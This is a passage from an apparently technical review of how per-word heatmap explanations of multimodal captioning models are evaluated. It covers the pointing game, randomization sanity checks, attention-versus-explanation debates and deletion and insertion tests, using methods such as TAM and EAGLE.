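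TAM also beat Grad-CAM on the combined score for all seven open models that Li and colleagues tried. Its object score on COCO ranged from 19.98% for InternVL2.5-8B to 29.12% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. ERCR, introduced in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has since raised the combined score on Qwen2-VL-2B from 39.10% to 44.45%. It computes the map on several transformed copies of the picture, so that the patch borders fall in different places, and averages the results.

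Most of TAM's improvement in the object score came from its noise filter. Li and colleagues tested the method's two parts separately. Subtracting the maps of earlier words, which they call causal inference, raised the score from 21.23% to 22.41%. The noise filter alone raised it to 24.82%, and both together gave 27.37%. When they replaced the filter with a Gaussian blur, the full method still reached 26.56%. A blur uses no information about the model, but because objects are mostly compact, smoothing a speckled map tends to bring it closer to an object's outline. The speckle may be noise, and the filter may uncover what the model used, but the score would rise even if neither were true.

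TAM and ERCR make opposite assumptions about which earlier words interfere with a map. TAM's context map gives the most weight to closely related words, while ERCR's gives the most to the least related ones, on the grounds that a related word's map may share real evidence with the target's. Each method beat its predecessors on the same score, so that score can't show which method describes the model better.

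The function-word score counts pronouns as function words, including possessives such as "his" and "her". If a model writes "her" after looking at a woman's face, the map should be bright there, but this score would penalize the map for that.

Li and colleagues write that their metrics "focus on plausibility instead of faithfulness", a choice that follows from their objections to altering the image. Liang and colleagues also call IoU a plausibility measure and treat deletion and insertion tests as measuring something else.

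Other work doesn't clearly separate localization from faithfulness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity, alongside tests that remove pixels. *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) has "Faithful Visual Explanations" in its subtitle, but its main benchmark compares maps with hand-drawn COCO outlines, which can't by itself show that the maps are faithful.

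### Swapping in another word's map

Li and colleagues replaced a word's map with a random earlier one, which they call a placebo test. The object score fell from 27.37% to 6.2%, and they conclude from this drop that the causal effect is significant.

On average, TAM's map for the right word fits the object much better than another word's map does. This rules out the possibility that TAM colours the most eye-catching object for every word, because swapping the maps would then not have reduced the fit.

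It is hard to tell from the 6.2% how much better, because Li and colleagues don't specify which earlier words they sampled. For "bananas" in the banana-tree caption, the candidates include "A", "is", "on" and "with". TAM is designed to darken the maps for such words, and a nearly empty map overlaps with hardly anything, so some of the drop may come from comparing bright maps with dim ones. Swapping maps only between objects, such as "cat" and "bananas", would be a stricter test.

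A program could also pass the placebo test without using the captioning model. For example, a separate object detector could colour the cat when given the photograph and the word "cat", and the bananas when given "bananas". Its score would collapse after the swap, just as TAM's did, although its maps contain no information about why Qwen2-VL-2B wrote either word. Checking whether a map depends on the model's weights at all requires a different test. In a medical trial, researchers measure the patient's outcome. The equivalent here would be the model's probability for "cat", but Li and colleagues measured only the map's overlap with an outline.

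### Earlier comparisons with people

Researchers were comparing models' maps with human judgements years before current multimodal models. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the parts needed to answer the question. Before comparing any model with the resulting maps, they tested the partly sharpened pictures on other people, who answered correctly almost as often from these (78.7%) as from the originals (80.0%).

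Das and colleagues then ranked the parts of each picture by attention and correlated the models' rankings with the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two people's rankings correlated at 0.623 on average, while the best model's reached 0.264. A program that never saw the question, and only predicted where people look when they view a picture freely, reached 0.497.

That program's lead came from marking the centre of the picture. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated with a simple central blob, the program's score fell to −0.063, while the best model still scored 0.114. By the first comparison, a program that had neither the question nor any access to the model would have given the better explanation of how a model answered questions.

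Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, extended the comparison to captions. They defined attention correctness as the share of a word's attention that falls inside the box people had drawn around the object it names. An early captioning model scored 38.4%, compared with 32.1% for attention spread evenly over the picture. The model scored 81.2% on large objects, against 73.6% for even attention, and 24.8% on small ones, against 12.0%. Scores should therefore be read with object size in mind, since the small-object score is lower but more impressive, at about twice its baseline.

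Liu and colleagues also found that captions with more correct attention were closer to the captions people had written. They read this as a sign that human-like attention makes for better captions. The link might also arise because some pictures have one large object that is easy both to find and to describe.

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used the location of heatmaps to study what captioning models relied on when they wrote "man" or "woman". Models of the time often chose the word from context. One model described a woman at a desk as a man, and the map for "man" lay on her laptop. Burns and colleagues wanted models to be "right for the right reasons", which here meant relying on the person. They trained a model called Equalizer to favour neither word when the person was masked out, then ran the pointing game with person outlines.

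"Women also Snowboard" made one set of maps with Grad-CAM. The other set came from blanking out one small square of the picture at a time, keeping the caption fixed, and recording how much less likely "man" or "woman" became. On this second set, the ordinary model's brightest point fell on the person 42.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a random point. For "man", Equalizer raised the figure from 40.4% to 51.1% on these maps and from 34.3% to 45.2% on the Grad-CAM maps.

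The pointing game is better justified here than in most uses, because the second set of maps already measures something close to reliance and the game is only needed to check where that reliance lies. The agreement with Grad-CAM adds some further support, although two methods can make the same mistake.

Burns and colleagues assumed the maps were roughly right and used the object outlines to judge the model. Li and colleagues instead judged the maps against the outlines, as if the model had used the object it named. When a map for "man" highlights a laptop, comparing it with the outline can't establish whether the map is wrong or the model relied on the laptop.

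### Why location is neither necessary nor sufficient

A faithful map can miss the object. *Top-down Neural Attention* shows two typical failures, in which the map landed on a tap instead of the sink and on ski poles instead of skis. The paper attributes these failures to the objects often appearing together. If the classifier had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was accurate, and the pointing game counted it as a miss because it correctly highlighted the tap.

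Suppose a model relies on the named object in 80% of pictures and on something nearby, such as a branch, in the other 20%. A perfectly faithful method would score at most 80% in the pointing game. An object detector could score 100% and rank first.

A faithful map can have a low IoU even when the model does use the object. Li and colleagues noticed that larger versions of InternVL2.5 had more precise maps that covered less of each object, and they suggest that larger models represent an object in fewer tokens. If so, a faithful map should shrink as the model grows, and its IoU may fall. Das and colleagues point out that if the question is what animal is in the picture, any region that contains the cat is sufficient to answer it. The *necessary* region is much harder to define, since people would probably still see a cat if random pixels were blacked out. The object's full outline is therefore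 a doubtful standard for what a model needs.

A map can also fail in the opposite way, by landing on the object while the model relies on something else. This is harder to catch because nothing looks wrong. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested for this failure by training two models of the same design on grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. One model's grids always contained extra red squares that weren't to the left of the circle, so it had to work out the positions. In the other model's grids, every red square was to the left, so it could get the right answer by counting red squares and ignoring the circle.

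An annotator would outline the red squares and the blue circle for both models. For the second model, a map that matched this outline would wrongly highlight the circle. Belsare and colleagues report that widely used explanation methods fail to distinguish the two models.

They call their answer key mathematically guaranteed, which is a slight overstatement. The proof concerns the correct answer to the question, and a trained network may still respond to shapes that don't affect that answer. The answer key is still much better evidence of what a model relies on than an outline alone, because they designed the training to produce a known difference.

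How much a map on the cat proves depends on how often the method also highlights the cat when the model relied on something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you are already 80% sure the model relied on the cat, so the odds are 4 to 1. The method lands on the cat in 90% of the pictures where the model relied on it and in 85% of those where it didn't. Seeing the map on the cat multiplies the odds by 90/85, which raises your confidence from 80% to about 81%. If the second figure were 30%, the same map would raise it to 92%. An average over COCO captions mixes the two kinds of picture, so you can't get the second figure from it.

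### Following up a suspicious location

None of this matters if the aim is to find objects. Li and colleagues suggest using TAM's maps for segmentation and counting, and the object's outline is the right standard for judging maps used in those ways.

For questions about the model, where a map lands is most useful for deciding what to test next. When the maps in Burns and colleagues' study missed the person, they more often fell on umbrellas, benches and suitcases for "woman", and on trucks, couches and pizza for "man". A list like this is a good place to start when choosing which COCO objects to test for their effect on the word "man".

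Li and colleagues give a similar example with two pictures of land birds on artificial water backgrounds, both of which the model called waterbirds. They conclude from the maps that the background caused the mistake. It may well have, but the water could be bright for another reason. If the model splits "waterbird" into "water" and "bird", TAM's map for the first token shows which patches resemble the word "water", so the water would probably light up no matter what led the model to say "waterbird". To test whether the background mattered, one could replace the water with forest, keep the bird and the earlier words the same, and see whether "waterbird" becomes less likely.

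The same check works on the banana-tree photograph. If the map for "cat" peaked on the branch, the obvious next step would be to paint over the branch. A map that peaks on the cat is less suspicious, but painting over the cat is still necessary to learn whether the model relied on it.

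## Does the map change when the model, the word or the image changes?

If a map explains why this model wrote "cat" about this picture, a different model, word or picture should usually give a different map. Each swap is a control test, and most only require computing another map and comparing it with the first. If the map stays the same when it should have changed, there is little point in asking whether it shows what the model relied on.

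### Replacing the learned weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard test of whether a map depends on the learned weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared maps from image classifiers, which give each picture a single label, before and after replacing the classifiers' weights with random numbers.

The cascading version of the test starts by randomizing the layer nearest the output and computing the map again. It then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact, to test which layers a map depends on.

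When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps showed no change, however many layers they randomized. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, failed in the same way. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map before and after full randomization.

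They also trained new networks on pictures with shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and can only guess on new pictures. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly this time, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit and would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels were shuffled. This test requires training a model from scratch, so it is much less practical for a large multimodal model.

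### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector is a simple program that marks where a picture changes sharply. It uses no model and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some explanation maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network answered "bird" can easily assume that the outline shows why the network gave that answer.

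They show how a network can produce edges without having learned anything. Take a network with one layer, which slides a filter of three by three weights over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output *f* at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where *w* are the filter's weights and *a* is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 where it was negative. Across a uniform patch of sky, *a* has the same value everywhere, so the gradient is the same everywhere too. Along the edge of a wing, *a* is 1 on some pixels and 0 on others, and the gradient changes. The wing's outline can therefore appear even if the weights are random.

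Multiplying by the picture also copies it into the map. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient over a series of pictures from blank to complete, then multiplies the average by the difference between the complete picture and the blank one. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out that multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, and the structural similarity between the maps from the trained and randomized networks fell by almost half.

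On a text classifier, the maps changed under randomization with or without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the method adds up the scores of all the entries in a word's vector, so positive and negative scores cancel. A multimodal model takes both images and text, so the image part of the map needs its own test. A method could pass the randomization test on the prompt's words while mostly copying the picture.

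People still judge maps of multimodal models by eye. Chen and colleagues call EAGLE's maps faithful because the maps align tightly with words such as "hat" and "smiling" in a set of example captions, although the researchers also have removal tests to support the claim.

### How similar is too similar?

Whether a map passes depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, and two measures of visual structure: SSIM, which compares small areas of the two maps, and HOG, which compares the directions of local edges. As a check, they compared real maps with random noise, and all the measures came out close to 0.

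The measures disagreed about integrated gradients. The rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and the bird remained visible in the map. Grad-CAM, which they counted as passing, kept an SSIM about as high as the two methods that failed.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of a medical image classifier, gives a more extreme case. After full randomization, one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means the scores are proportional. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches in each map was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

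An invented example shows how this can happen. One map has the scores 10, 11, 14 and 10, and the other has 11, 10, 10 and 14. The brightest patch has moved, yet the cosine similarity is 0.97, because all the scores are large and positive. After min-max normalisation, the cosine similarity is 0.

SSIM can also fall while rank correlation stays high. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 after a classifier's last three layers were randomized, but its SSIM fell to around 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because such scores can stay deceptively high. For the "cat" map, rank correlation and the overlap of the top patches seem the best choices, since faithfulness concerns the ranking of regions.

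### When the picture has only one thing in it

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures confounded the 2018 results. When the picture is a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the label. The two networks' maps would then agree even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the photographs have the same problem, because most show one centred object.

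They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, they paired a photograph from a first group of classes, such as espresso or banana, with one from a second group, such as baboon or payphone. Only the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both the espresso and the baboon when the network was random, but only the espresso after training.

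In another task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape. The maps marked whichever of the two the network had learned to name. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, which is a weakness because edge detectors can produce similar-looking maps. Edge detection alone is unlikely to explain their espresso result, though, because an edge detector would have outlined the baboon too. They conclude that a method should still depend on the model, but that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Their work suggests testing captions on a crowded photograph, because in a picture with one prominent cat, even a random network's map has few other places to highlight.

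### Tests beyond classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. This is closer to captioning because each map explains one output among several. They randomized the weights of three detectors and scored the maps for 15 images on six visual criteria, such as whether the randomized detector's map still traced edges. A higher score means the map was more sensitive to the weights.

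| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The choice of detector affected the results more than the choice of method. EfficientDet-D0 has none of the units that guided backpropagation modifies, so the method is the same as the plain gradient on that detector. Faster R-CNN leaves a checkerboard pattern in the maps before and after randomization, which keeps the SSIM between them high. Padmanabhan and colleagues pass every method in their results section but only EfficientDet-D0 in their conclusion. Because the study used so few images and had no fixed pass mark, it mainly shows that passing on one network doesn't mean a method will pass on another.

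No one seems to have published a randomization test of per-word maps on a current multimodal model. The closest work is probably *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), which ran the cascading test on DeiT-small, an image classifier built from attention layers. Its maps deteriorated as it randomized more layers.

A randomized captioning model would write gibberish, so anyone running the test on one would have to hold "A" fixed and ask for the map of "cat". Some results are predictable. Kang and colleagues' top-ranked head in LLaVA-1.5-7B sits in layer 14 of 32. Randomizing all the layers above it can't change its attention weights, since the model computes them first. The model would have stopped writing "cat", but the map from that head would be the same. A projection map, such as the first step of TAM, would probably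 change at once, because the cascade starts by randomizing the weight vector for "cat".

### A different word in the same place

If we compare the map for "cat" with the map for "bananas" later in the caption, both the word and the text before it change. A cleaner control keeps the picture and the preceding "A" fixed and computes maps for several possible next words. Gradient and projection methods can do this even for words the model would never choose, because the model scores every token in its vocabulary at this point.

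| Word after "A" | What to expect | What would count against the map |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | Low scores everywhere | The cat is as bright as in the map for "cat" |
| "bananas" | Higher scores on the bananas | The brightest area stays on the cat |
| "dog" | Some overlap with "cat" | The map is identical to the one for "cat" |

TAM's function-word score is also higher when the map for "is" is dark. The control needs the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities, because probabilities must add up to 1. Painting over the cat makes "cat" less likely, so other words gain probability even if the cat had no direct effect on their scores.

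"Dog" is the most useful word to compare with "cat", although some overlap between their maps is reasonable because fur and four legs are evidence for both animals. To find what favoured "cat" over "dog", one can map the difference between the two words' scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fur adds 2 to both scores, while the ears add 1.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog". The difference map gives the fur 0 and the ears 1.

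A plain attention map fails this control because the model computes the attention weights at "A" before it chooses the next word, so "cat", "dog", "bananas" and "is" all share one map. The map may show where the chosen heads drew information from, but it can't show why the model wrote "cat" instead of "dog". Weighting the attention by its gradient gives each word its own map, since the gradient depends on the word.

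### A different picture behind the same word

Another test is to force the model to output "cat" for a photograph of the same tree without the cat. The scores before normalisation should fall, and the spot where the cat sat should no longer stand out. If that spot stays as bright as before, the map probably reflects the branch or the position in the frame.

This control could also show what counts as low activation, which Lv and colleagues need for their rule that low activation everywhere means the model is guessing from the text. The scale would come from scores for "car" on many photographs without cars.

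A bright patch away from the cat doesn't prove the map wrong, because a squirrel in the tree might also raise the score for "cat". *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents another method for per-word maps, describes a model that mentioned noodles when the image contained none. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region that looked nothing like noodles, and *GLIMPSE* correctly concludes that the image doesn't support the word. But the map doesn't show whether the region misled the model or the method highlighted it by mistake.

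A picture with two cats can test whether the map distinguishes between them. Suppose a grey cat sits on the left and an orange one on the right. If the text so far is "The", the map for "grey" as the next word should be brighter on the grey cat, and the map for "orange" should be brighter on the orange one. If both maps highlight the same cat, or each highlights the wrong one, that counts against the maps. Flipping the photograph should move the bright areas with the cats.

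The word "cat" is harder to test. After "The grey", the model may rely mostly on the grey cat, and after "The orange", mostly on the orange one. But a plain projection map for "cat" would be the same in both cases, because the vectors at the image positions don't depend on the caption. If painting over each cat in turn showed that the model's reliance had shifted, the unchanged map would be wrong in at least one case. A map that highlights only one cat after "A" isn't necessarily wrong, because either cat may be enough for the model to say "cat".

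### Changing the attention instead

All these controls change something else and check whether the map follows. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, did the reverse, changing the attention weights and checking whether the output followed. Their models read a text, such as a film review, with a network that passes over the words in both directions and gives each word a vector **h**. A single attention layer then combines the vectors into a prediction:

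$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t \mathbf{h}_t\Big)$$

Here α<sub>t</sub> is the attention weight of word *t*, **θ** is a learned weight vector, and σ turns the result into a probability.

They argued that if attention explained the prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared how the measures ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was only about 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and the effect of leaving out a word.

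Changing the attention weights should also change the prediction, but Jain and Wallace found that it often didn't. In one negative review, the attention peaked on "waste", but shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also found a very different set of weights, peaking on "was", that kept the output nearly the same. The exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words were decisive and changing the attention did change the prediction.

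They suspect the vectors are the problem. Each word's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so the vector for "was" may carry much of what "waste" contributed. In an invented example, if two words' vectors both contribute −4 to the score, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same sum as 0.1 and 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights by hand for each text, although a trained part of the model normally computes them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They then managed to train whole models that made nearly the same predictions with different attention, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's hand-set examples.

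To check whether the attention weights held useful information, they gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights had therefore picked out informative words, and did so better than those from the model trained to attend differently.

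This is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the words with the most attention caused a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. They think the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to get faithful scores for the inputs when other methods exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, didn't expect the debate to be resolved soon.

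The question about the "cat" map is one of faithfulness, so Jain and Wallace's doubts apply, although their numbers come from small text models with one attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test would transfer well. On two sets of news texts, they found that models with equal attention weights did almost as well as models with learned ones, and concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same test in a captioning model would make the chosen heads spread their image attention equally over all patches. If "cat" stayed just as likely, those heads' original attention pattern would not explain the word. A map built from only three heads could easily fail this test.

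### Why a map can pass and still rank the regions wrongly

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomization test with a test that covers parts of the picture. Guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomization test, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers covered regions in the order each method's map ranked them. This disagreement suggests that the randomization test doesn't measure how well a method ranks regions.

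Part of the gap comes from noise. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance of the two maps within a small area, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and *C*<sub>2</sub> is a small constant. For two maps of random noise, the covariance is about 0, so the whole factor is close to 0 and the "method" passes with an excellent score. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which helps them to pass.

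A faithful map may also stay partly the same when a model's layers are randomized. Randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers filter out the grass, the layers above can't respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after. Some networks also have connections that carry information around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so its maps should have stayed similar too. Language models have the same kind of connections, and in a captioning model the whole vision encoder lies beneath the language model.

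*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. They are necessary only if they randomize the whole model and use pictures on which the map should change. Showing that they are not sufficient takes no experiment. If the maps from the original and randomized models are both reversed, so that the brightest patch in each becomes the darkest, the rank correlation between them stays the same. A map that passes on rank correlation with the cat ranked highest would therefore also pass with the cat ranked lowest.

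## Does the word "cat" become less likely when the highlighted region is removed?

Deletion and insertion tests, unlike a randomization test, compare a heatmap's ranking with what the model does when the picture changes. The experimenter removes regions of the picture in the order the heatmap ranks them, or adds them to a blank picture in that order, and records the probability of "cat" after each step.

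### Following the map's order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the two tests their usual form, although *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes a similar measure from 2016. A deletion test starts with the complete photograph. The experimenter paints over the highest-ranked region, asks the model for the probability of the word, paints over the next region as well, and continues until nothing is left. The result is a curve of probability against the share of the picture removed. The area under it is

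$$\text{area} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{i-1}+p_i}{2}\,(x_i - x_{i-1})$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability after *i* steps and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share removed by then. If the map ranks the regions that the model relies on first, the curve drops early and the area is small.

Suppose the banana-tree photograph consists of four regions of equal size, and the experimenter holds "A" fixed. One map ranks the cat first, and another ranks the bananas first. With invented numbers, the probability of "cat" might fall like this:

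| Regions removed | Map that ranks the cat first | Map that ranks the bananas first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.30 (cat) | 0.88 (bananas) |
| Two | 0.25 (branch) | 0.85 (leaves) |
| Three | 0.22 (bananas) | 0.28 (cat) |
| Four | 0.20 (leaves) | 0.20 (branch) |
| Area | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The map that ranks the cat first has an area of ¼ × (0.60 + 0.275 + 0.235 + 0.21) = 0.33. The other map scores worse because "cat" stays likely until the cat is removed.

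The final probability of 0.20 is the language prior, because no usable image content is left. Every ranking ends at this value, so it sets a rough lower bound on the deletion area. If a word had a prior of 0.80, even a perfect map would have a deletion area of about 0.80 or more. Deletion areas are therefore easiest to interpret when we compare different maps for the same word.

An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores regions in the map's order, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. If the cat is restored first, the invented probabilities might be 0.20, 0.80, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90, for an area of 0.77. If the bananas are restored first, they might be 0.20, 0.23, 0.25, 0.86 and 0.90, for an area of 0.47. Insertion tests whether a region is enough to make the word likely without the rest of the picture, whereas deletion tests whether the word stays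 likely once that region is gone.

A map can do well on the deletion test and badly on the insertion test, or the reverse. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, where secondary evidence helps to build up a nearly empty picture. A paper that reports only one of the two scores may therefore favour one style of map.

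### Holding the caption still

Li and colleagues reject these tests for multimodal models because each altered picture may lead to a different caption. They also consider the amount of computation unacceptable, because the model has to run again for many combinations of regions and words.

A fixed prefix avoids the first problem, and Petsiuk and colleagues had already used one in 2018 to make heatmaps for a captioning model. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they computed one map for "horse" with only "A" before it and another for "carriage" with "A horse and" before it. They also made a map for "white", which wasn't in the caption.

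Liang and colleagues test ERCR with a fixed prefix, as Chen and colleagues do with EAGLE, and measure the drop in the logarithm of the probability:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(\text{"cat"} \mid \mathbf{x},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{"A"}) - \log p(\text{"cat"} \mid \mathbf{x}_{\text{masked}},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{"A"})$$

Checking a finished map is also fairly quick. At the speed of EAGLE's search on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a deletion curve with 64 regions would take around 13 seconds.

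But fixing the caption causes problems for later words. To score "bananas" after someone has painted over the cat, the model has to continue "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green", which contradicts the edited picture and which the model would probably never have written for it. The fixed prefix also hides any influence the cat may have had on "bananas" through "perched" and "tree", because it supplies those words whether or not the cat is visible. These problems matter little for "cat", which follows only "A".

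The probability of "cat" can also fall because the model words the caption differently. Suppose painting over the cat's pale face lowers the probability of "cat" after "A" from 0.90 to 0.50 and raises that of "black" to 0.35 (invented numbers), because the model is now more likely to write "A black cat". The test would record a large drop, although the model still recognises the cat. To check for this, one could also have the model write several new captions and count how many mention a cat anywhere.

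Words with several tokens also need care. If a model splits "bananas" into "ban" and "anas", the second token is almost certain once the first is in place. Suppose removing the bananas lowers the probability of "ban" from 0.70 to 0.10 and leaves "anas" at 0.98. The sum of the two probabilities, which EAGLE uses, falls by only 36%, but their product, the probability of the whole word, falls by 86%.

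If the answer is a single word, the experimenter can remove regions and let the model answer again. Chen and colleagues did this with wrong answers to questions about whether an object was in the picture. They removed regions in the order each map gave and watched for the answer to change. Removing at most 10% of the regions corrected about twice as many errors with EAGLE's maps as with the best competing method's, on each of the three models they report.

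### Four methods on COCO captions

For their test of per-word maps, Chen and colleagues had four open models describe COCO photographs. The prompt asked for one factual sentence of no more than 20 words and told the model to leave out anything not clearly visible. They selected words that named an object with a hand-drawn box, computed a map for each word with four methods, and ran the deletion and insertion tests. They also played the pointing game, once with the object's box and once with its outline. The results for two of the models were:

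| Model and method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Hits on the box | Hits on the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B: EAGLE | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B: TAM | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B: iGOS++ | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B: LLaVA-CAM | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B: EAGLE | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
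| LLaVA-1.5 7B: TAM | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B: iGOS++ | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B: LLaVA-CAM | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, iGOS++ pointed to the object's box more often than TAM did (67% against 54%). But restoring regions in TAM's order raised the word's probability faster, with an insertion area of 0.58 against 0.48, and TAM was also slightly better on deletion. Choosing a method by the boxes alone would therefore have favored iGOS++, even though TAM was better at finding what the model relies on.

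This doesn't mean the model relied on something outside the object. Insertion and deletion use a map's whole ranking. A map could put its brightest point on the cat's nose but rank the leaves above the rest of the cat.

The table also allows a comparison with chance, which Chen and colleagues don't report. With the same fill, painting over regions in one order produces the same pictures as restoring them in the reverse order. A random order is as likely as its reverse, so random rankings have equal insertion and deletion areas on average. A map that does better than chance should have a larger insertion area than deletion area.

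On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the insertion score exceeds the deletion score by 0.26 for TAM and 0.13 for iGOS++. On LLaVA-1.5, the difference is 0.03 for iGOS++, close to 0 for LLaVA-CAM and −0.03 for TAM. If both tests used the same fill, these three methods ranked image regions for LLaVA-1.5 about as well as a random ranking would, even though iGOS++ pointed to the right box 66% of the time.

Chen and colleagues blame TAM's poor result on its use of activation maps, which they consider informative only in stronger models. This explanation may be wrong, because Li and colleagues measured an average overlap of 27.65% between TAM's maps and the object on LLaVA-1.5-7B, about the same as on Qwen2-VL-2B. Such maps seem unlikely to miss the box 82% of the time, so the two groups may have run TAM differently on LLaVA. The sample for LLaVA-1.5 also seems to be just 77 words, since every hit rate is a multiple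 of 1/77, allowing for rounding.

EAGLE wins every column, but its insertion and deletion areas are not independent evidence. Its insight score is the height of the insertion curve, and its necessity score is 1 minus the height of the deletion curve. Added up over a full ranking π of *N* equal regions, the quantity that EAGLE tries to maximize is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{N} F(\pi_{1:r}) \approx N\,(\text{insertion area} + 1 - \text{deletion area})$$

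EAGLE's search optimizes scores that resemble the tests used to evaluate it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with whole captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, each score mostly improved the test it resembles. When the search used only the insight score, the insertion area was 0.698 and the deletion area was 0.525. Adding the necessity score left insertion almost unchanged, at 0.701, and improved deletion by lowering it to 0.460.

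EAGLE's search also found partial pictures that made the model more confident than the complete photograph did. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a word's highest probability during insertion averaged 0.92 with EAGLE's ranking and 0.80 with LLaVA-CAM's. Every insertion curve ends with the complete photograph, so the average for complete photographs can't have been above 0.80. A picture that shows only the cat may make "cat" more likely because it leaves nothing else to mention. In that case, the cat is enough to produce the word, but the model was less confident when it captioned the complete photograph.

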